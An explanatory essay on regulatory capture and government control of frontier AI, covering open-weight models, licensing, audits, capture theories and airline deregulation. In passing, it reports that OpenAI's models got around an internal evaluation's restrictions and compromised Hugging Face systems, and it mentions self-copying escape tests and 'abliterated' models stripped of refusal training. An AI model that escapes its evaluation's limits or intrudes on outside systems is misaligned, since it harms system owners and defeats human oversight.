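# Regulatory capture and government control of frontier AI: which concerns hold up

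## The dispute over government control of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that build these models used to decide for themselves when to release them and to whom, but governments now influence that decision. For example, the newsletter Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked the AI company Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, seemingly because officials feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people.

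Critics expect government control of frontier AI to lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. They think the largest AI companies will shape the rules, and that the rules will hurt smaller competitors, especially those that publish their models openly. Others reply that many of these warnings are about rules nobody has proposed.

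### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

Some of the dispute over whom a law would cover comes from two different definitions of "frontier" AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced systems in existence. The two definitions cover much the same models at any one moment, but they diverge over time. Last year's best model stops counting as frontier under the 2024 definition as better ones appear, but it still counts under the 2023 definition. Because a model of given ability gets cheaper to build, the 2023 definition also comes to cover smaller and smaller firms.

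A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and lets customers use the model only through its service, so it can refuse a request, fix a fault, bar a user or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that users like open-weight models because they can adapt them to their own needs, and because rival hosting firms offer the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing.

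A government can restrict a closed model by dealing with one company, and it can change its decision the next day. It can effectively restrict an open-weight model only before publication. Afterwards, officials can put pressure on the websites that store the file and the firms that serve the model, but copies remain on private machines. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several sites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Safeguards do not reliably survive publication either. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) describes "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

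Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case against powerful open-weight models on the loss of control once they are released. Supporters of open weights agree that nobody can withdraw a released model, but they see this as an advantage because no company can take the model away from them.

### The levers of control

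The mildest measure is to require developers to publish a safety plan stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. This doesn't set a level of safety that they must reach. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) think that disclosure may favour established firms, because large companies have staff to write such documents and small ones often do not.

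An outside audit adds a check by someone other than the developer, but its value depends on who controls the auditor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil-rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, it appears to have severely narrowed the audit's scope, and it showed the result only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes a similar complaint about the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive the reports. An audit rule can also benefit the firm that helped write it. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, built an audit tool and then lobbied for the New York City law that made such audits compulsory.

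In pre-release testing, the developer hands over a finished model before launch, and testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it, such as help with a biological weapon. A company with other products on sale can wait for the results more easily than a newcomer with only one product, and it may also see the test early. In July 2026 the White House sent a draft of its testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. He considers the framework voluntary in name only.

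Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to release a model, or even to train one, and the government can revoke that permission. Lawmakers can spare small developers by setting a coverage threshold, a level of computing power, spending or revenue below which the rule does not apply. Licensing could harm competition because existing licence holders gain from making new licences hard to get. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by physicians to a higher chance that a US state will license health-care occupations.

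Licensing can also arise without a law. The White House had no specific authority to hold back Mythos, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have hurt its relationship with the government. Transformer reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". This raises a concern distinct from capture, which is that an administration with this much discretion can use it for its own ends, whatever the companies want.

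Export controls, the bluntest tool, forbid a company to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners without permission. They can take effect very quickly, as in the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026. Software is hard to track across borders, so governments have mostly aimed these controls at hardware. Hardware controls can help American firms, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy advanced chips will find it harder to undercut them. OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to tighten the chip limits, according to Tom's Hardware.

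### How the dispute began in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy demanded two or three reforms in plain English, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

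Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest threshold for regulation to use, but that a list of dangerous abilities would be more accurate. He said the computing threshold would have to move up or down as algorithms improved. He wanted regulation to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and to leave start-ups, researchers and open-source developers largely alone. But he also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer to watch. A critic could cite that remark as strong evidence of a capture motive, although Altman added that there must be enough providers to give consumers a choice.

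At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured a safety review before wide release, called capture an obvious danger of a new agency: rules might look like action, achieve nothing and "keep out the little players". The big companies also disagreed with one another. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed Altman shortly afterwards. IBM's witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

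*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and gave the licensing idea its fullest early defence. Eight of its 24 authors listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI. The argument has three premises. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model. And models spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. For example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 for under $600 by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments should set safety standards, require developers to report to them, and enforce the standards, through licensing if necessary.

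The best-known paper advocating licensing recommends it only for the riskiest activities and says it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper warns that regulators with too little expertise would depend on the industry for information, which could lead to capture. Even expert regulators could strengthen incumbents, so it says the rules should actively work against this. It suggests ordinary remedies, such as including many interest groups in the rulemaking, using independent experts, requiring a waiting period before officials take industry jobs, and subsidizing small developers. Advocates of licensing therefore did not overlook capture. It is fairer to question whether these remedies are strong enough, and the paper gives them little more than a footnote.

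In June 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They said nobody could enforce a licence for long, because falling costs would let too many people build a given model for any government to police them. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of training Falcon, then among the best open language models, at less than $1 million. They also argued that licensing would leave the most advanced models to a handful of companies, and that when thousands of applications depend on one model, they share its security flaws.

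These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a rule that nobody can enforce should not be able to shut anyone out. Both can be true only if the rule can be enforced against some people but not others. A start-up with an address and investors will obey it, while a criminal or a foreign laboratory may not. This is possible and would be the worst outcome, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not show that it would be the usual one.

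Advocates of openness pressed related points that summer. Guha and colleagues cite the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the AI Now Institute on the cost of licensing for small developers, and the programmer Jeremy Howard on how openness helps outsiders find security flaws. *Frontier AI Regulation* also thanks Howard, among others, for feedback. An early policy brief from the same Stanford-led group, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), advised against a single AI super-regulator and favored incident reports and third-party audits under government supervision. So the academic critics still wanted the state involved, but through lighter measures.

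Altman supported a licensing agency in 2023, but by May 2025 he was telling the Senate that America needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down", a large shift that Fortune (2025) noted. In July 2026, after his company's models had broken into outside systems, he said he was open to mandatory testing before release, provided it was the right version.

### The two positions today

One argument against government control is that compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to the size of the firm. Another is that officials who write rules for frontier models need to know how those models work, and most of the people who can tell them work for a few companies. Those companies face urgent competition from open-weight models, which are much cheaper to use. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the best of these only a little over four months behind the leading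 closed American models. The companies therefore have good access to officials just when a safety rule against open weights would be most valuable to them. The leading labs are also asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. The harm from a rule would be hard to detect afterwards, because nobody can count the models it kept from being built.

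David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, both make this charge of capture, though their politics are very different. Von Thun warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He does not oppose regulation, and points to the European Union's AI Act as a way to keep both the industry and geopolitical rivalry from determining what safety means. Researchers also have a stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a big problem for research. That fear was strong during the open-weight dispute of July 2026.

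Supporters of government checks argue that open-weight models need to be checked before release, because no later rule can recall a published model that turns out to help people make weapons. They also argue that developers should not be the only ones checking, because their incentives differ from the public's, an assumption Schuett and colleagues state explicitly. This argument gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shakeel Hashim adds in Transformer that governments will step in anyway when a model frightens them, as the White House did with Mythos, and that clear rules with concrete thresholds are better than improvised requests.

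Amodei and thezvi hold versions of this view. OpenAI holds a weaker one, asking for a national framework that it has not spelled out. Among lawmakers, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on safety plans, incident reports and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper also reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for the labs.

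### How warnings and dismissals overstate

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, would require a hobbyist to get a licence to publish a model, so warnings that either would are mistaken. According to thezvi, the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut a model down, and it covers only models that a company hosts.

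People who dismiss the warnings can also misread the bill or the warning itself. Thezvi complained that opponents treat every such bill as an attempt to kill open source, and admitted in the same passage to not having read the FRONTIER Act in full. The opponent in question had conceded that the bill does not kill open source, and objected that the regulator could move the thresholds. Replying that the bill puts no restrictions on open models in practice does not address that objection. Thezvi also grants that no law can deal with catastrophic risk and still let anyone publish any open model. If that is right, an effective law would eventually have to restrict some open models, and it is reasonable for opponents to ask which ones.

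Another error is to treat a possible outcome as a certain one. The text of a law can show that a regulator *could* lower a threshold, but predicting that it *will* takes evidence about who sets the number, what limits them and who is pressing them. Guha and colleagues mostly use "may" and "potential" when they write about market concentration, while Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that only a handful of companies *would* be able to build the best models. People who dismiss such concerns are often falsely certain too. On the Kill Switch Act, thezvi argues that a White House that wanted to ban open models already has other tools, and that this bill won't force one that doesn't want to. The first point is a good argument, because what matters is the power that a bill adds. The second relies on the intentions of one administration, but a statute can stay in force under several.

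The last error is to infer companies' motives from what they stand to gain. Closed-model companies would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open weights, but one that sincerely feared open weights would say much the same things in Washington as one that only wanted to be rid of a cheap competitor. Von Thun avoids this mistake, calling many of the companies' safety views "very genuinely held". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of their calls for a slowdown very suspicious. Timing is better evidence than benefit alone, but it is still weak here because as Chinese open-weight models improved, they became both a bigger commercial threat and a bigger safety risk.

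Cases in which safety and profit conflict would be better evidence of companies' motives. In one such case, in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a state bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue. Weeks later, Axios reports, OpenAI endorsed a milder bill without those provisions. Anthropic's choice looks sincere, since the stricter bill would bind Anthropic itself. But a rich company might make the same choice if it expected the tests to hurt poorer competitors more. Distinguishing between these motives is a task for the theories of capture.

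Defenders of control make the same mistake when they discount the case for open models because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made it in July 2026 and Nvidia sells the chips. Huang did have a financial interest, but that has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous. Defenders make a subtler version of the mistake when they assume the rules are harmless because the safety advocates are sincere. People acting in good faith can still capture a regulator. An official who has nobody else to ask will adopt the industry's view of what is dangerous, and Amodei may believe what he tells policymakers even if the rule they write leaves his company with fewer competitors.

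## What theories of capture predict and what would prove them

Economists have several theories of how an industry comes to control its own regulation, and most of them go back to a 1971 article by George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Until then, the usual view was that governments regulate to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea.

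### How an industry acquires a rule

Stigler starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the government for four kinds of favour: money, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers want margarine suppressed), and fixed prices. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry with enough political power will usually try to control entry. Stigler uses this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

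The public lets this happen because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule raises prices by $5 a year for each of 100 million households, and the money goes to five companies. Each company gains $100 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists and campaign contributions. A household would lose more than $5 worth of time by spending an evening reading the bill. Most households will never find out about the rule, but the companies will remember which politicians refused them, so politicians who need votes and money have reason to side with the companies.

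Frontier AI fits part of this account well. A few companies would gain from a barrier, and open-weight models are the kind of cheap substitute that Stigler expected an industry to act against. But Stigler also thought some industries have little use for barriers because nobody could enforce them. Bus companies, for example, can't stop people from sharing cars. A ban on possessing open models would be similarly hard to enforce because people can keep copies of published weights on private machines. A closed-model company therefore has more to gain from a rule that keeps businesses from using those models.

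Stigler also expected a barrier to be harder to get when the people it would harm are organised. In his data, licensed professions worked for businesses less often than unlicensed ones did, and businesses have a reason to resist licensing. Cloud firms that host open-weight models, companies that build products on them, and the chipmaker Nvidia can all afford to lobby, so Stigler's theory predicts that closed-model companies would face organised opposition if they sought a barrier.

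Politics also gives small firms more weight than they have in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. We would therefore expect an AI law to include a coverage threshold that exempts small developers, even if big companies helped write it.

The economist Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976, arguing that each further favour to an industry wins a politician some support from the industry and loses some from everyone else, so the politician stops before the industry has everything it wants. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) says that regulators balance the demands on them and so serve at least some part of the public interest. Peltzman has also pointed out that a rule can do good on balance and still hurt small competitors. Conversable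 Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites drug-safety requirements and the American bank reforms of 2010, whose high costs large firms can more easily afford. So a testing rule for AI may still be worth having even if it favours the big laboratories.

### Regulators who depend on the firms

Stigler says little about how an agency might deceive the legislature that created it. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat Congress and the agency as separate actors with different information. A firm knows more about its business than Congress does and makes extra profit from this, for instance by overstating its costs, so Congress pays an agency to investigate. If the agency finds evidence that would let Congress cut the firm's profit by, say, $10 million, the firm gains by buying the agency's silence for anything less. The firm can offer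 officials the prospect of a well-paid job instead of a bribe.

In this model, an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant than when it gains from informing it. Congress can counter this by choosing rules under which the firm profits less from hidden information, though such rules also weaken the firm's incentive to cut its costs. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews other models in which firms influence officials through job offers, selective information or threats.

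AI developers have an unusually large knowledge advantage over their regulators. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that agencies struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and that even those people won't know how companies use it. Officials then ask the companies for advice, and the companies may recommend their own procedures as "best practices", knowing that rivals with less money or different designs will find them hard to follow. This worry is plausible, but Dickinson's detailed example is about privacy rather than AI. It is a 2018 California law that drew partly on language from lobbyists.

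The large companies' knowledge advantage over regulators is much greater for closed models than for open ones, which any competent laboratory can download and test. Laffont and Tirole's theory therefore gives more reason to fear that regulators will be too lenient toward the companies' own models than that the companies will mislead regulators about open ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected industry to oppose costly rules but found that companies sometimes feared losing them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Politicians can then repeat the Baptists' argument in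 public while receiving money from the bootleggers.

The theory is most useful for examining the details of a rule. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and just as much drinking. In the 1999 article, Yandle lists clues that bootleggers shaped a rule: it prescribes a technology instead of a result, treats newcomers more strictly than existing firms, or exempts what existing firms already do.

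Safety campaigners and closed-model companies could form a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition against open weights. A rule that every developer must be able to switch off every copy of its model should arouse more suspicion than a rule that no model may give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Any developer can try to meet the weapons rule because it sets a result, whereas the switch-off rule prescribes a design that no open-weight developer could adopt. The switch-off rule might still be right if switching models off is the only way to stop some danger, and the campaigners would not be wrong just because the companies profited.

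One company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Yandle noticed that in the debate over the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, bootleggers had started to make the Baptists' arguments themselves. An AI laboratory could make such arguments sincerely if its researchers fear open weights for safety reasons, even while its investors fear them for commercial ones. Yandle also remarks that once somebody explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. Because the pattern appears behind good and bad rules alike, finding it does not show that a rule is bad.

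### Kinds of capture, and executive leverage

Stigler and Yandle mostly describe entry-barrier capture, in which established firms use rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that corrosive capture, in which firms weaken, delay or remove the rules that bind them, has been more common in recent decades. One reason they give is that lower costs benefit every firm in an industry, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

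AI companies have given observers at least as much reason to look for corrosive capture as for barriers. The White House accord left audits to the companies' own boards, and OpenAI, which once requested a licensing agency, now requests an unspecified national framework. A national framework can weaken regulation if it overrides stricter state laws, as Carpenter and Moss say federal bank regulators did to state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. This evidence doesn't prove corrosive capture, but a critic who looks only for barriers may miss the more likely problem.

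In cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's outlook without any bribe or threat. The legal scholar James Kwak thinks this happens when regulators begin to identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, and avoid conflict with people they meet often. Wallach summarizes his account in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Carpenter and Moss's book. From outside, cultural capture looks much like persuasion by good arguments, and Engstrom complains in *Corralling Capture* that it starts to resemble the ordinary marketplace of ideas. An official who accepts a laboratory's warning about biological weapons may have absorbed the industry's outlook, or may simply have heard a sound warning. Carpenter and Moss therefore demand the same proof for cultural capture as for any other kind, and Kwak grants that cultural capture may not meet their definition.

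Executive leverage is the reverse of capture, with the government putting pressure on the firms. Stigler briefly acknowledged the possibility when he mentioned industries that the state singles out "to be used for alien purposes". An administration could, for instance, hold back a company's model until the company dropped a lawsuit or changed its political donations. Making a regulator more independent of the industry helps against capture but does nothing about pressure from a president. A law defining when officials may hold back a model would help with that, provided a court can enforce it. The two problems can also occur together, since restricting one laboratory benefits its rivals, who may have asked for the restriction.

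Sometimes an industry-friendly policy reflects neither problem. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, two political scientists, studied mine safety and found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence. One possible result, in a phrase of theirs that Wallach quotes, is "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". If voters elect a president who promised to go easy on AI companies, and the president does so, the policy may be bad, but the companies have not necessarily captured anyone.

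### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process or result in which regulation, as written or as applied, turns "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favourable decision does not meet this definition, and neither does a result that benefits the industry but that the industry did not bring about.

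Their standard of proof has three parts, and a full case for capture needs all of them:

1. The accuser has to offer a model of the public interest that is "defeasible", which means that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. Policy has to have shifted away from that public interest and towards the interest of the industry.
3. The industry has to have intended this shift and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

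To show that a hypothetical licence for open-weight models resulted from capture, a critic would first have to say what the public interest requires, perhaps a licence only for models that make weapon-building substantially easier. The critic would then have to show that an early draft roughly matched that standard and that a later draft covered every large open-weight model. Finally, the critic would need records showing that closed-model companies asked for the change and that officials made it because of them. If officials had received alarming new test results between the two drafts, those results might explain the change instead.

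Stigler required much less proof. He held that one should deduce a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation moves income around, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. A firm can benefit from a rule because of a mistake, a coincidence or slow drift in an agency, or because a good rule happens to suit it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that officials may be representing the people who elected them, or may have sound reasons to treat firms differently.

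Stigler's own study of truck-weight limits in the early 1930s shows why capture is hard to prove. He found that states set lower limits where railroads carried freight over shorter distances and so faced more competition from trucks. This is consistent with railroad lobbying but doesn't show that any took place. He also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which a government that cared only about its roads would do as well. Stronger evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Damage to the road does not depend on how many stations a truck serves, so it is hard to think of a public-interest reason for the difference.

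Neither a company's support for a rule nor its benefit from it proves capture. The company may expect a harsher rule otherwise, or prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. It may already do what the rule requires, or believe that the rule is right. Even a frank statement of motive is only partial evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made "of great use to the railroads", and scholars have cited the letter as evidence of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. Similarly, a leaked memo in which an AI executive hoped that licensing would eliminate open-weight rivals would be good evidence of intent, but no evidence that the regulator went along.

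This standard is very hard to meet. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator, is probably the best American candidate for capture, yet Carpenter and Moss concede that even there part of the proof "remains elusive". They accept that their standard may miss some real capture because they think false diagnoses are far more common. So a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that there was none, especially where meetings are private and nobody publishes the drafts.

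### Complexity can look like capture

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter credit the political scientist Nolan McCarty with another reason to distrust appearances. Suppose an agency that cares only about the public wants to regulate a complicated activity. The firms already understand it, and the agency could learn it only at great expense. The agency can ban the activity, leave it alone, or write a rule with the industry's help and accept that the industry will tilt the rule in its own favor.

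Suppose the ideal rule would be worth 50 to the public, the tilted rule 20, a ban 0 and no rule −10. An honest agency that lacks the knowledge to write the ideal rule will choose the tilted one. An outsider who compares 20 with 50 will conclude that the industry has captured the agency, although the agency's other options were all worse. In McCarty's model, a legislature may even prefer an agency sympathetic to the firms, because such an agency may make better use of what the firms know.

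Wallach objects that the result depends on two doubtful assumptions, that an agency could find out the effects of its rules if it spent enough and that firms fully understand the harm they may do to society. The assumption about firms looks especially weak for frontier AI, where one of the main arguments for licensing is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even to the developer. If the laboratories don't know the danger either, their help is worth less to a regulator than McCarty's model implies, and independent testing is worth more. Moss and Carpenter also warn against assuming that complexity leaves only a choice between a ban and no regulation. They cite American drug regulation as a complex field in which the agency still obtains good information.

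### When to repeal and when to repair

Even when capture is proven, what to do about the rule depends on whether the capture is weak or strong. Capture is weak if it lowers the rule's net benefit but leaves the rule worth having, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, B is the rule's benefits, K is its costs, C is the loss from capture, and η (eta) is the net benefit the rule must reach to be preferable to an alternative. Without capture, the rule is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if B − K − C < η.

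Suppose a testing rule for frontier models brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $60 million, and the cutoff is $10 million. Without capture, the rule yields a net $40 million. Now suppose the large laboratories persuade officials to approve only the testing firms they already use, which wastes $20 million a year. The rule still yields $20 million, which is above the cutoff, so the capture is weak. Repealing the rule would lose that $20 million, while approving more testers could recover the $20 million being wasted.

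If the laboratories also use the rule to keep open-weight rivals off the market, the loss might rise to $50 million. The rule's net benefit is then 100 − 60 − 50 = −$10 million. This is strong capture, and the government should repeal the rule unless it can remove the capture. The cutoff for strong capture is C′ = B − (η + K), which here is 100 − 70 = $30 million. A loss of $35 million would therefore count as strong capture, even though the rule would still have a net benefit of $5 million. That makes sense if the cutoff represents what a replacement could achieve.

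Whether a rule is worth keeping depends on its benefits and costs as well as on how much influence the industry has. Suppose two rules each cost $70 million. A rule with benefits of $200 million could lose $100 million of them to capture and still be worth keeping, but a rule with benefits of $75 million would not be worth keeping if it lost more than $5 million.

This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows B. Suppose the rule's only benefit is to make a $10 trillion catastrophe less likely. If it lowers the yearly chance by one in 100,000, the benefit is $100 million, as in the example. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, the benefit is $10 million, and the rule isn't worth its $60 million cost even without any lobbying. Two people can therefore agree on everything the companies did and still disagree about whether the capture is strong, because they disagree about the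 danger.

Repeal is also the wrong answer to strong corrosive capture, because abolishing a safety rule that companies have already weakened gives them the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the rule, and if necessary the agency, with one that works.

Anyone who favours repeal should also say who would make the decisions afterwards. Dickinson would leave most new technology to general law, such as suits for damages. Engstrom doubts that moving decisions elsewhere avoids capture. The congressional committees that write detailed laws hear from the same interests, and parties that appear in court repeatedly, as a large AI company would, tend to get better results there.

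### Safeguards

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare in the United States, and they credit safeguards that already exist. Their review covers these, along with some proposals for extending them:

- Several regulators can share authority over an industry, so that a company has to win over more than one.
- Agencies can publish draft rules and take comments, which lets outsiders object before a rule takes effect.
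- Press coverage can alert voters to what an industry wants, and to what has gone wrong.
- Governments can appoint representatives for consumers, or give independent consumer groups a formal role.
- Agencies can build up their own scientific staff, with careers that don't depend on the industry, and can consult academics and state or local officials.
- Agencies can recruit from varied backgrounds and appoint "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view.
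- Courts can strike down decisions that rest on poor reasoning or evidence.
- A White House office that reviews regulations from every field can check their costs and benefits. It could also review agencies' failures to act, and press them to check later whether a rule worked.

Some of these safeguards would work less well for AI. Splitting authority among agencies makes sense if the danger is a secret bargain between one agency and the firms, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. But if the danger is that regulators know too little, as in McCarty's model, splitting a small group of experts among several agencies leaves each agency more dependent on the laboratories. White House review may protect an agency from the industry, but it gives the president's staff more influence, which adds to concerns about executive leverage. Academic advisers can also have conflicts of interest. The economist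 Luigi Zingales argues in Carpenter and Moss's book that economists lean towards business because they need its data and hope for its jobs. AI researchers who need access to a laboratory's models would face similar pressure.

Most of the list also assumes the government makes a formal rule. Engstrom thinks open rulemaking is fairly well protected from capture and that people should worry more about individual decisions, such as whether to enforce a rule against one firm. By that reasoning, the White House's request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos was very exposed to capture, because outsiders had no draft to comment on and courts had no formal order to review. Rivals could have lobbied for the request, or officials could have made it for political reasons, and the public would have had trouble finding out.

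### The trouble with "the public interest"

Proving capture depends on knowing what the public interest is, and the theory doesn't define it. Some people measure it by what elected majorities repeatedly choose, and others by adding up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between them. The two measures could easily conflict over open-weight models. Voters frightened by a cyberattack might want strict controls, while an economist might find the controls too costly because they would remove low-priced competition. A law imposing those controls would then serve the public by the voters' measure but benefit the closed-model companies at the public's expense by the economist's.

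Engstrom adds that people can defend almost any policy as in the public interest, and that a claim of capture requires a guess about what regulators would have done without the industry's pressure. He finds little solid evidence for classic Stigler-style capture, since dispersed groups often win and concentrated ones often lose. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner has suggested retiring the term because firms used to capture regulation but now mostly fight it.

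Wallach mainly objects to how people use the word "capture" in argument. Someone who calls an agency captured can avoid having to show that its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of the industry. Both sides of the AI dispute argue this way when they dismiss a proposal because of who would gain from it.

Carpenter and Moss's requirement of a defeasible model partly solves the problem, because it makes each side say what evidence would change its position. Supporters of restricting open-weight models would have to say how much help a model may give an attacker beyond what existing tools provide, and which test results would show the restriction to be unnecessary. Opponents would have to say which results would persuade them to accept one.

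## What regulation did to competition in other industries

American AI developers have never worked under a licensing law, so people usually base predictions about one on other industries. Critics cite airlines, railroads and radio as industries that turned their regulators against competitors. Researchers can check this claim against decades of hearings, private letters and rejected applications. Economists have also measured how newer rules affected the number and size of firms in a market, though these studies rarely examine who asked for the rules.

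### Airlines

In 1938 Congress created a regulator later called the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). An airline needed the Board's certificate to fly a route between states and its approval to change a fare. Airlines already flying kept their routes, but a newcomer had to prove that the "public convenience and necessity" required another service.

Between 1950 and 1978, 79 airlines applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly the major interstate ("trunk") routes, often at lower fares, and the Board accepted none of them, according to Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*. He also counts 86 new airlines that had entered the market in other ways since 1938, so the barrier applied to the main routes rather than the whole industry.

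The Board had no authority over airlines that stayed inside one state, so critics could compare their fares with the ones it regulated. In a debate published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), Senator Edward Kennedy pointed out that flying the 456 miles from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32, while flying the 399 miles from Boston to Washington cost $56. Part of the difference came from how many passengers each plane carried. Pacific Southwest, a Californian airline, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 percent of them, carrying about 95 passengers. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same type of plane and filled 55 percent, carrying about 67.

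Airline executives replied that the comparison was unfair. The state airlines flew short, busy routes and served no meals, while the national airlines said they used profits from busy routes to maintain service to small towns. Kennedy's investigators examined several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy of this kind. Meals made up about 2 percent of the ticket price, by American's own figure.

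*Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, made a more careful estimate. It recalculated the trunk airlines' costs, assuming they had used their planes in ways closer to Pacific Southwest's. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 exceeded the estimated fares by an annual average of 22 to 52 percent, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO warned that these figures were only rough, and that passengers would have had to accept fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights.

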